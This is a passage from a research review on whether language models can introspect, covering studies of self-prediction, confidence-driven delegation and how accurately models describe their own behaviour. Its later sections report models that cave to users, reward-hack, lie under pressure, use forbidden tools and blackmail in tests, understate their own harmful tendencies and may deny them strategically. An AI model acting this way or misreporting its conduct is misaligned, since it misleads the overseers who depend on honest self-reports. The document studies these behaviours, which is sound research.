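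Many models still tended to keep the questions they could answer, but the effect was weak. The highest partial correlation between earlier success and the decision to answer was 0.3, and few models showed an effect on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better. The decisions correlated more strongly with the models' earlier uncertainty (how evenly they had spread probability over the answer options) than with their earlier success, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. The effect shrank but generally remained when selected models had to decide before they were allowed to answer, so the answer options did not compete directly with the option to delegate.

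Surface cues often influenced the decisions at least as much as this uncertainty. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated questions with numerical answers although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team beat the better of the two players working alone, by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science problems and 8.6 on the short-answer factual questions. When asked directly for their confidence, the same models gave ratings that depended more on surface cues and, in most cases, less on their earlier uncertainty.

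These controls mostly account for what people find hard. Bao and colleagues found that human difficulty ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with models' failure rates on one mathematics collection and 0.54 on the other. Controlling for human difficulty therefore leaves much of the difficulty that models share uncontrolled. Ackerman's results show that models act on something beyond the listed cues, but another model might have made the same decisions. All the models in that study took the same initial tests, so using the share of other models that answered a question correctly as another control could help settle this.

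*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared confidence with difficulty in 11,000 trials with obscure factual questions. A statistical model explained 14% of the variation in the language model's behaviour using question difficulty, and 24% using the language model's confidence instead. Using both explained only 0.1 percentage points more than confidence alone. The language model's behaviour thus depended far more on its confidence than on measured difficulty. But a model can act consistently on a signal that poorly predicts whether it is right. Confidence would also look more important than it is if difficulty was measured only roughly.

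In Ackerman's second test, the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question from the earlier test, is told that its previous answer was wrong, and has to choose again without seeing that answer. To succeed, it must work out what it would have answered and choose something else. To account for answers that would have changed anyway, Ackerman subtracted the rate at which answers changed after a neutral message saying that the response had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best achieved only about half of the possible improvement.

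Some models might have achieved this by choosing at random, picking implausible options or answering more erratically. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies explained. They tended to switch to the option they had ranked second in the first test, as expected if they could identify their first choice and avoid it. However, Ackerman did not ask other models to guess the original answers, and another model may be able to identify the option GPT-4o is most likely to choose just as easily.

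## Can a model predict its own answers better than another model can?

Ackerman's Second Chance Game had no outside observer, but an earlier self-prediction experiment by Binder and colleagues included one. They published it in October 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Researchers on both sides of the debate still use it as a starting point.

### Questions about an imagined answer

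Binder and colleagues ask a model about a reply it has not written. For example, they ask what the second character of its response would be if someone asked it for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. If the model would have replied "Togo", the right answer is "o". To find out what it would have replied, they put the original question to the same model in a separate conversation, at a temperature of 0.

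The researchers asked the model to predict a property of its reply, such as the second letter, because it could have predicted the whole reply by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked" and answering the question. They also did not let it write out any reasoning, since it could then have written "Togo" and copied the second letter, which anyone reading its output could also have done.

Binder and colleagues also asked models to predict the first or third word of a reply, whether it would start with a vowel, whether a number would be even, or whether a choice would be the more wealth-seeking one. The prompts included unfinished Wikipedia sentences, sequences of animals, multiple-choice questions and business dilemmas. They trained the models on six datasets and tested them on six others, using the same properties in both. A model might therefore practise predicting the second character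 of Wikipedia completions and then be tested on the second character of its continuations of animal sequences.

Each model trained on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on the unseen datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 3.1 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. Before training, the models had done about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question.

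These gains overstate what the models learned about themselves. Before training, they refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and refusals counted as wrong answers, so part of the improvement came from being more willing to answer. This does not affect the comparisons between finetuned models, which rarely refused.

### Training an observer on the same facts

To test for privileged self-access, Binder and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first. For instance, they trained GPT-4o on as many examples of Llama's behaviour as Llama itself had been trained on, in the same mixture. Finetuning slightly changes how a model answers, so they took these examples from the finetuned Llama, the version GPT-4o would have to predict.

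Llama predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers with 31.8% accuracy, a difference of 17 points. GPT-4o is the more capable model, so general ability cannot explain Llama's advantage. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. GPT-3.5's advantage over its observers was only 0.8 points.

GPT-4o's advantage in predicting its own answers is smaller, about 8 points, against the best observer, GPT-4, which predicted them with about 42% accuracy, according to a results grid in the paper's appendix.

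More examples would probably not have helped the observers. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. It was still 35.1% after 30,000 in this analysis, so Llama's advantage may be nearer 13 points than 17. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose only from 34.9% to 35.7% when it was told that the questions were about another model, instead of being addressed as "you".

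### Runner-up answers and changed behaviour

The training examples contained only the answer a model gave at a temperature of 0. Binder and colleagues nevertheless found that the models could partly predict how often they would give each answer at a temperature of 1. For example, if a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time.

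The researchers sampled 20 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and measured the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies. When Llama predicted the second character of the animal it would name, the gap was 23.0 percentage points without training, 21.3 after training on another model's behaviour (cross-prediction) and 8.7 after training on its own (self-prediction). GPT-4o also did better with self-prediction training on all four properties that the paper reports. Llama did worse with it when predicting its ethical choices, where the gap was 25.3 points after self-prediction training and 19.5 after cross-prediction training.

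Binder and colleagues also tested whether the models had just memorised facts about their habits. After GPT-4o's self-prediction training, they finetuned it again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. This changed how it answered many other prompts. Where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. The contrast was stronger for GPT-4 (33.6% and 12.2%) and weaker for Llama. When Llama predicted whether its answer would be among certain options, it matched its old behaviour 70% of the time and its new behaviour 30%.

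This experiment had no outside observer. Binder and colleagues argue that another model with the same data would be unlikely to shift in the same way, which seems right for something as arbitrary as the first word of a reply. But GPT-4o's highest score, 76%, was for its ethical choices. An observer who knew it had been learning from Claude could have guessed that those choices would move towards Claude's.

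### Simulating the answer

Accuracy fell steeply for later parts of a reply. After training, GPT-4o predicted its first word correctly 62% of the time, its second word 15% and its third 9%. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of a reply, or whether a film review would be favourable. They also failed to predict whether the question "Are you sure?" would sway them, or whether an answer would be correct. The training also did not consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge, such as whether copies of a model can coordinate their answers.

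Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism that fits this pattern, which they call self-simulation. Before writing anything, the model computes the answer it would give and then extracts the requested property from it. For example, suppose the model is asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". Some of its layers compute "Fuji", as they would if the model were completing the sentence. Later layers then extract the second letter, and the model writes "u".

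A network already computes the first word of its reply, so it can use that word to predict its answer. It would normally have to write the first two words before it could compute the third. Self-simulation would also explain why the models could predict their runner-up answers, since the network scores every candidate word.

People can do something similar. If someone asks a woman for the second letter of the first animal that comes to mind, she may think of a tiger and say "i". Nobody else could have known this, but she could give the answer just by thinking of a word and spelling it, without examining her own mind or knowing why she thought of a tiger.

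A different model using the same method may arrive at "Everest" and answer "v". Self-simulation can therefore produce a self-advantage without any monitoring of internal states. Singh and colleagues accept that it gives a model privileged access, because an outsider can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt, but they point out that it requires nothing second-order. The model takes the letter from "Fuji" without having to represent the fact that it is about to say "Fuji". Lindsey similarly attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, and does not think the advantage shows that the model is aware of its own processing.

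Binder and colleagues did not look for these steps inside the networks, but their comparison of each model's predictions with every model's answers contains a strong hint of them. They trained nine models to each predict a different model, and all nine matched their own answers better than the answers they were trained to predict. GPT-4, trained on GPT-4o's behaviour, matched GPT-4o's answers 42% of the time and its own 53%. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, matched Llama's answers 32% of the time and its own 42%. The training examples seem to have taught these models how to identify a property of an answer, while the answer still came from their own layers.

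In an exploratory analysis, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a similar effect when models read test questions and predicted another model's scores. The predictions correlated more strongly with the predicting model's own scores (0.28) than with the other model's (0.21).

This puts the observers at the same kind of disadvantage as the observer's probe in *Masked by Consensus*, which was likely to be wrong wherever the two models' results differed. Some of Llama's 17-point lead may exist because GPT-4o's own answers influenced its predictions. An observer without answers of its own, such as a statistical classifier trained on the same 30,000 examples, would not have this bias.

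### A model resembles itself most

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object to comparing a model's predictions about itself with those of a very different model. A model's answers to questions about behaviour tend to match the behaviour of similar models, and the model most similar to it is itself. Llama could therefore predict Llama's behaviour better than GPT-4o can, even without special access to itself.

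To test whether a model has any advantage in predicting its own answers, an experimenter should compare it with another model that is a near-copy of it. Suppose a woman guesses what her identical twin will order in a restaurant by imagining what she would like herself. She will probably do better than a stranger, though she has no access to her sister's mind. A test of whether the sister has any advantage in predicting her own order should therefore compare her with the twin rather than a stranger.

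Song, Mahowald and Hu tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. They did not finetune them. They chose linguistic tasks because a model's preference between two sentences is directly measurable from the probabilities it gives them. For two sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ that differ in one respect, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", the direct measure is

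$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

A positive value means that the model is more likely to write the first sentence.

The other measure comes from asking the model about the sentences, for example which of the two is better English, 1 or 2. It uses the probabilities of the two replies. Since models may favour whichever option comes first, Song, Mahowald and Hu asked in both orders and took the average. If $p_1$ is the prompt with $S_1$ first and $p_2$ the prompt with $S_2$ first, then

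$$\Delta\text{Meta} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{"1"}\mid p_1)}{P(\text{"2"}\mid p_1)} + \log\frac{P(\text{"2"}\mid p_2)}{P(\text{"1"}\mid p_2)}\right]$$

They then correlated each model A's judgements with each model B's probabilities, including when A and B were the same model. If a model has privileged self-access, its judgements should fit its own probabilities better than they fit a near-copy's probabilities.

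To separate this from mere resemblance, they used a regression, which can be written as

$$r(\Delta\text{Meta}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_B) = \alpha + \beta\, r(\Delta\text{Direct}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_B) + \gamma_{AB}$$

The $\beta$ term captures how similar the two models' probabilities are, and $\gamma_{AB}$ depends on how the models are related. They may differ only in the random numbers that training started from (seed variants), be the raw and assistant versions of one model, belong to the same family, or be unrelated. The value of $\gamma_{AB}$ is zero when A and B are the same model, so it would be negative for every other relationship if models had an advantage in predicting their own answers beyond what similarity explains.

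### Grammar and word prediction

The first experiment used 1,048 sentence pairs from a grammar benchmark and a linguistics journal. For the main analysis, Song, Mahowald and Hu kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

All the models picked the grammatical sentence more often than chance with either method. But the two methods often disagreed within a model, and the correlation between its judgements and its probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Similarity between models mattered ($\beta = 0.10$), but there was no sign of a same-model effect. The $\gamma$ term was about +0.05 for unrelated models and for members of the same family, which is the opposite direction from a same-model effect. It did not differ significantly from zero for seed variants or for raw and assistant versions.

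The positive terms do not necessarily mean that models have better access to others than to themselves. A model's probabilities correlate perfectly with themselves, so every comparison of a model with itself lies at the top of the similarity scale. If the true relationship flattens out there, a straight line will predict values that are too high for these comparisons.

In the second experiment, the models saw the beginning of a text and chose the better of two next words. The experiment used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and the random strings have no right answer, so two models cannot agree on them merely because both are right. The result was the same for all four sources, and when only the largest models were included.

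These experiments are evidence against the idea that a model's statements about language come from privileged access to its own probabilities. They are weaker evidence against self-prediction of the kind Binder and colleagues studied, because asking which sentence is better English is a question about English rather than about the model. A model can answer it from what its training text contains about grammar, without drawing on the process by which it writes sentences. The low correlations suggest that this often happens, and they limit how large a self-advantage the experiments could show.

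The closest copies, the seed variants, were also among the least suitable models. They were available only in the OLMo family and were text predictors with 7 or 13 billion parameters and no training as assistants. Larger models' judgements fitted the probabilities better. Song, Mahowald and Hu acknowledge that other settings, such as larger commercial models, might give a positive result.

### Near-copies in the earlier experiment

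Binder and colleagues published a grid that allows a rough version of the near-copy test. For example, they finetuned one copy of GPT-4 on GPT-4's behaviour and another on GPT-4o's. Both copies began as the same network, so the second can act as a near-copy that observes the first. The table compares the best near-copy with the best observer from a different network.

| Target | Accuracy of the target itself | Copy of the target, trained on another model's behaviour | Different model, trained on the target's behaviour |
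|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 44% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 70B | 49% | 35% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38% | 35% | 37% |

When Binder and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama, a copy of the target model predicted the target's behaviour better than a different model did, even though only the different model had trained on examples of that behaviour. Similarity between the predictor and the target therefore matters a lot, as Song, Mahowald and Hu argue. The targets still predicted themselves better than their copies did, by 3 to 14 points. But the copies had been trained to predict a different model, which probably made them worse at predicting the target. Binder and colleagues did not train any copy on the target's behaviour, so this gap could greatly overstate the advantage of self-prediction.

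The experiment with Claude's answers comes closer to meeting the objection. GPT-4o is nearly the same model before and after the extra finetuning, yet on prompts where the two versions disagreed, the later version's predictions matched its own answers better than they matched the earlier version's. General similarity between the versions cannot explain this result, but self-simulation can, because a network whose answers have changed will also simulate different answers.

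A near-copy is nevertheless very hard for the target to outpredict. Suppose a target reads off its own answer correctly half of the time, and a copy would give the same answer as the target on 95% of prompts. By simulating itself, the copy would predict the target correctly at least 47.5% of the time. The self-advantage would be at most 2.5 points, even though using a copy as the observer does not weaken the target's access to its own answer. To detect such a small difference, an experiment would need thousands of prompts, or a selection of prompts on which the two models disagree, which puts the copy at a disadvantage.

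It is also debatable whether a near-copy counts as an outside observer, since it has no access to the target's hidden states but its own are almost the same. The near-copy is the right comparison for testing whether a model has a special mechanism for knowing itself. If the aim is to find out whether Llama is worth asking about Llama, GPT-4o is a reasonable comparison, because few people who want to know about a model have a near-copy of it but no way to question the model itself.

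### Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π*, from March 2026, reports a self-advantage in models without finetuning. The π in its title is a model's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the model will write the word $a$ after the text $s$. The paper calls a model introspective about some function $f$ of its policy, such as the second word of its reply, if the model can accurately compute $f$ directly. This is policy introspection. The paper does not test mechanistic introspection, which would also involve the model's weights or hidden states.

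The paper's benchmark, called Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. They cover three kinds of policy introspection, which concern the near future, the distant future, and the prompt behind a given text:

- The model predicts a particular early word of its reply to a creative-writing prompt.
- It reads an ethical dilemma and predicts, without reasoning, how likely it will be to choose each of two options after reasoning step by step.
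- It reads a text that it generated and picks out the prompt that led to it from among several paraphrases.
- It writes ten clues to a secret word, from which a fresh copy of the same model has to guess the word.

The experiments used eleven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. On average, models predicted their own behaviour more accurately than other models did (p = 0.021). Models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on the others. Llama was the best at predicting its own words, with 60%, but scored only 42% at identifying prompts, where Grok led with 61%. All the models scored above 90% on the clue task, so it hardly distinguished them.

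The similarity objection applies fully here. The observers were ordinary other models, the most closely related being pairs such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the paper does not control for similarity. It also selected tasks on which the models' outputs differed a lot, which makes both a self-advantage and an effect of resemblance easier to detect. In the clue task, a copy of the model that wrote the clues presumably associates the same things with a word, so it could do well without self-knowledge.

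The selection of dilemmas adds a bias. *Me, Myself, and π* started with 750 and kept the 196 on which three models disagreed strongly about what to do. Two of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were also among the models tested. Their answers helped determine which dilemmas were kept, which made them more likely to mispredict each other. The comparison also averages over observers instead of using the best one.

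In the word task, a model asked for the first word of its reply can just start replying, a shortcut that Binder and colleagues had ruled out. The same problem affects an experiment on how models might learn to introspect. *Me, Myself, and π* trained Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with random labels from a list of 50, then asked what its first or second word would be. The model became better at naming the right label, although its training had not included this prediction task. But the prompt contained the original question, and the experimenters had restricted the output to the 50 labels, so the model may just have produced the label it had learned for that question.

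### Predicting the outcome of reasoning

*Me, Myself, and π* tests whether a model can predict what it will decide after thinking a dilemma through. The paper averaged the model's answer probabilities over ten rounds of written reasoning, then compared this average with the model's prediction of it and with the model's immediate answer to the dilemma. GPT-5.2's prediction was much closer to the average than its immediate answer was. The paper concludes that models have latent access to their long-term behaviour.

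Caution alone could produce this result. The paper measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$KL(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose reasoning leads a model to give option A a probability of 60%. An immediate answer of 95% for A would have a divergence of 0.56 (using natural logarithms), whereas a forecast of 50%, which contains no information, would have one of only 0.02. A model might well become more cautious when someone asks it to forecast the outcome of long deliberation. To rule this out, the experimenters could have compared $p'$ with another model's forecast of $p$, dilemma by dilemma, or with a version of $p^*$ that was less extreme across the board.

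The paper also looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-32B. It used the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's hidden states into word scores as if that layer were the last, and found that the forecast and the immediate answer diverged at layer 60. Attention, the process by which a layer draws on earlier parts of the text, also differed. When the model was forecasting, attention from the last token was spread more evenly over the prompt, which the paper calls attention diffusion. Transferring a forecast's attention pattern into the immediate-answer run accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the forecast and the immediate answer.

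This is causal evidence that attention contributes to the change in the answer, but it is weak evidence for or against privileged self-access. The paper conjectures that diffuse attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model would be thinking harder about the dilemma rather than consulting any fact about itself. Asking the model how a careful philosopher would decide might have the same effect.

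### Why the studies disagree

Finetuning explains part of the disagreement. Binder and colleagues found that without finetuning, only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common answer, and only slightly. Song, Mahowald and Hu mention finetuning as a possible reason their result differed. Models may need practice at answering these unusual questions, just as Koriat and Ackerman's observers had to do the learning task before they could interpret what they saw. But *Me, Myself, and π* found an advantage without finetuning, and another study found no consistent advantage with it.

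*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models to estimate how likely a given edit to a prompt was to change a model's answer. Each model then made these estimates for itself and for another model. Qwen could predict changes in Llama's answers better than Llama could, but Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did show an advantage in predicting themselves. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depends at least as much on a model's general ability as on which model it is predicting.

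A model's advantage in predicting its own answers probably depends more on the type of question than on the training. Self-simulation works best when the question is about a property of something the model is about to compute anyway, such as the first word of its reply. Binder and colleagues asked mostly about such properties and found large advantages. A model estimating the effect of an edit would have to simulate its answers to two prompts and compare how often each would occur. It doesn't need to simulate itself to judge which of two sentences is better English.

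On this account, the positive and negative results are compatible. The positive results show that some models can use an answer before writing it, but not that a model represents its own states as its own. Models may still have some further access to themselves, and prompts on which a target model and its near-copy give the same answer could help detect it. If both models only simulate themselves, and the copy has had the same training in predicting the target, they should predict the target equally well on those prompts. If the target did better, the reason could not be that its answer differed from the copy's.

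## When a model describes how it generally behaves, is the description about that model?

A model that can predict its next answer may still be unable to describe accurately how it tends to behave. Developers often care more about these tendencies, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it, and they can't test every situation in which people will use the model. Asking the model takes little effort, but its answer may describe chatbots in general rather than that model.

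In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested this by comparing models' predictions about their own behaviour with what the models do.

### Predicting where a model gives in

In their sycophancy evaluation, a model answers multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, with 20 questions per subject. The user then insists that a different option is correct. The task is to predict the model's sycophancy rate for each subject, which is the share of its correct answers that it abandons.

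Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer, and it predicted 0 for every subject. They then showed it the exact questions and averaged its predictions by subject. These averages had a correlation of 0.20 with the rates at which Llama actually changed its answers. The average rates for other models had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's rates, so they predicted where Llama would change its answers better than Llama's own predictions did.

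The correlation measures whether the predictions rank the subjects correctly, not whether their overall level is right. Predictions of 40%, 50% and 60% would have a correlation of 1 if the true rates were 10%, 20% and 30%. A constant answer, like Llama's 0, does not rank the subjects, so it counts as a correlation of zero.

The study covers nine evaluations and twelve model entries. Six entries are small and medium-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar used one part of the data to choose the wording of their questions, and wrote down 13 expectations before scoring the rest. Nine of these held exactly and one held partly.

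A low correlation could also mean that the behaviour was too noisy to predict. Suppose a model gets 16 of 20 questions right in a subject and would give in on 30% of such questions in the long run. With only 16 questions to test, chance would typically move the measured rate by about 11 percentage points, so even perfect predictions of the long-run rates would have a correlation below 1 with the measured rates.

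The noise ceiling is the highest score a perfect predictor could be expected to get. To estimate it, Blandfort and Pawar simulated pairs of repeated measurements and took the square root of the correlation between them. For example, a correlation of 0.64 between repeats gives a ceiling of 0.8. They dropped 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, six because the measurements were too unreliable and nine because the model never showed the behaviour.

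### Comparisons that take the self out of the answer

The table gives average correlations with the target model's measured rates.

| Source of the prediction | Information | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Target model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Target model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| Target model, about itself | Its rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
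| Outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | The target's rates in other conditions | 0.28 |
| Target model, about itself | Exact test items | 0.24 |
| Target model, about AI agents in general | Exact test items | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers, each about itself | Exact test items | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | No answers from any model about itself | 0.53 |

More information improved the self-reports. To test whether they also contained self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar used a generic-subject question, which replaces "you" with "capable AI agents in general". If the self-reports drew on information specific to the model, this change should make the predictions worse. With the exact items, the self-report scored 0.03 lower than the answer to the generic question (95% confidence interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher).

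The two questions could produce equal results even if the model has some access to itself. A model that reads a test question may work out its own answer whichever model it is asked about, as it seemed to do when predicting other models' scores. Its generic answer would then draw on private information too.

A different comparison closes this gap by checking whether models' answers about themselves fit their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. The models' item-informed answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of only 0.02. In the data used to choose the wording, the self-advantage was 0.21 on one evaluation and 0.17 on another, but on the final test it was −0.11 and 0.03, respectively.

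The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted the target even better, at 0.35. This shows that a first-person answer can be accurate about a model that didn't give it. But averaging many answers removes noise, so comparing 0.27 with 0.25 is a fairer test of whether one model has an advantage over another.

The outside analyst's performance is also evidence against the explanation that a model can make special use of its own record. Given the same history, the analyst did better than the targets, though Claude Sonnet 4 may simply read such records better than the smaller models do. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of the six smaller models read its own history and those of the other five. The average correlation was 0.24 for a model's own history and 0.25 for another model's.

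The other models' measured behaviour is used to show what a self-report adds to knowledge of how models generally behave. It isn't a baseline that a self-report has to beat, since testing models takes more work than asking one a question. Plain self-reports added nothing detectable. Self-reports with the exact items had a small partial correlation of 0.12 with behaviour after controlling for the other models' average (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). This came mainly from sycophancy and an evaluation of demographic bias.

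The remaining signal might be self-knowledge, or it might come from how the model reads the questions, in ways the other models' average doesn't capture. If it were self-knowledge, a model that gives in unusually often in some subject should also predict a higher rate there for itself than for AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar found no such pattern. The correlation between the two differences ranged from −0.03 to 0.05 across four versions of the test.

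### How much there was to know

A model can have a self-advantage only if it behaves differently from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. With $r_{\text{pool}} = 0.6$ and $c = 0.8$, the model-specific share is 0.44.

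The last two columns of the next table give the correlations when models saw the exact items.

| Evaluation | Rate to predict | Model-specific share | About itself | About AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Right answers in a subject | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Reward hacking | Picking a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | Giving up a right answer | Intermediate | 0.37 | 0.43 |
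| MASK | Lying under pressure | Intermediate | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| τ²-bench transfers | Handing an airline customer to a human | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| DiscrimEval | Deciding differently by an applicant's age, sex or race | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| τ²-bench violations | Breaking the airline's policy | 0.97 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
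| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | Not given | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The lack of a self-advantage on the capability evaluation is almost uninformative. The same subjects are hard for different models, so even perfect self-knowledge would add very little to general knowledge of which subjects models find hard.

DiscrimEval is a better test because models differ a lot in their biases, the exact items contain everything the model will see when it decides, and there are 33 conditions to rank. The self-report still scored the same as the generic answer.

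The two τ²-bench measures also have a large model-specific share, and on both the self-report scored 0.20 higher than the generic answer. This advantage may not reflect self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves did about as well on transfers (0.21) and better on violations (0.24). Each measure also has only seven conditions. The models saw only the start of a long interaction, so a model might know its own tendencies and still fail to predict how the conversation would go.

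The shares are upper limits on what self-knowledge could add, because two models may differ in stable ways that neither could report. The shares also depend on which models are compared.

### Flattering answers

The word "you" affects the level of the answers much more clearly than their ranking. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On the capability evaluation, where a high rate reflects well on the model, plain self-reports were 7 points higher than generic answers. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so their written expectations didn't cover it.

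People have a similar bias. According to *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, an implausibly large number of people consider themselves better than average, and the tendency is strongest for moral qualities such as honesty. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes evidence that language models' answers to personality tests also lean towards favourable traits.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic-subject question because it reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7. But it didn't make the typical prediction more accurate, since the average absolute error was 25 points for self-reports and 27 for generic answers. For reward hacking, self-reports were only 2 points too low on average, while generic answers were 31 points too high.

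Human raters also disagree with models' self-descriptions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares self-reports with detailed human ratings for the nine models that had both. The two were unrelated or inversely related on every trait except verbosity. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it the most guarded of the nine.

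### Ignorance or denial

A model that says it would never use a forbidden tool may be stating a rule, as a person does when saying "I don't lie", rather than predicting its own behaviour. In a check on the six smaller models, 72% of the individual self-reports were exactly 0, compared with 49% of the answers to the same question about AI in general. On PropensityBench, every model denied the behaviour in every condition.

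Models can be more likely to deny a behaviour when the question makes it sound more incriminating. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75% when the description was vague, but 0% when the description made clear that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points.

The models might therefore have information about their behaviour that they do not report. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed the list experiment from survey research. The model gives only the number of behaviours on a list that it would engage in, once with the sensitive behaviour included and once without it. The difference between the counts gives a rate for the sensitive behaviour without the model having to report it directly. On four evaluations, these rates had an average correlation of 0.00 with the models' behaviour.

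Blandfort and Pawar reworded the question in slang and added that models do this all the time. Llama 4 Maverick, which had responded with flat denials on PropensityBench, then gave answers with a correlation of 0.47. The same wording failed on the other models they tried. Even for Maverick, it isn't clear whether the hidden information was about Maverick or about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar accept that their tests cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. They also could not detect whether a model had recognised an evaluation and behaved better because of it.

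### Larger models

The self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better than those of the smaller models on the four evaluations suitable for comparing model sizes. The difference in correlation was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement is possible. Across all twelve entries, models with more general knowledge tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance.

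When the larger models saw the exact items, their predictions matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they matched their own. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that any improvement comes from a better understanding of how AI assistants behave.

### Training a model on its own record

If models lack self-knowledge, developers could try to teach it to them, but training a model's descriptions of its behaviour can also change the behaviour, because the same weights produce both.

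Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models to predict how often they would answer yes to various families of questions. They scored each model on its yes-bias, meaning how much more readily it endorses a behaviour when doing so requires answering "yes" rather than "no". They then measured the behaviour again.

| Model | Correlation with own behaviour, before | Correlation with new behaviour, after | Correlation with old behaviour, after | Change in behaviour |
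|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

After training, Qwen described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama partly describes the model it was before training, but in their figures, Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. Training may have moved Llama's behaviour and its predictions in the same direction.

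Finetuning can also make a model more typical, which makes generic self-reports more accurate. On DiscrimEval, finetuning raised the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour by 0.22, but it also raised the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's by 0.13. At most, the remaining 0.09 reflects knowledge specific to Llama. The gains did not carry over consistently to other evaluations.

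Training on single answers didn't help either. It raised Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its next reply from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its self-reports about general behaviour only went from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest, but haven't tested, that self-simulation can work for a single reply but not for a rate across many situations, because that rate isn't present in any one computation.

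### Models that describe a newly trained tendency

Other experiments show that a self-description can follow a change in a particular model. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned models to choose the riskier of two options. Neither option was labelled as risky in the training examples. When asked afterwards about their attitude to lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. The conversation contained no record of their earlier choices, and a description of AI in general would not have changed like this.

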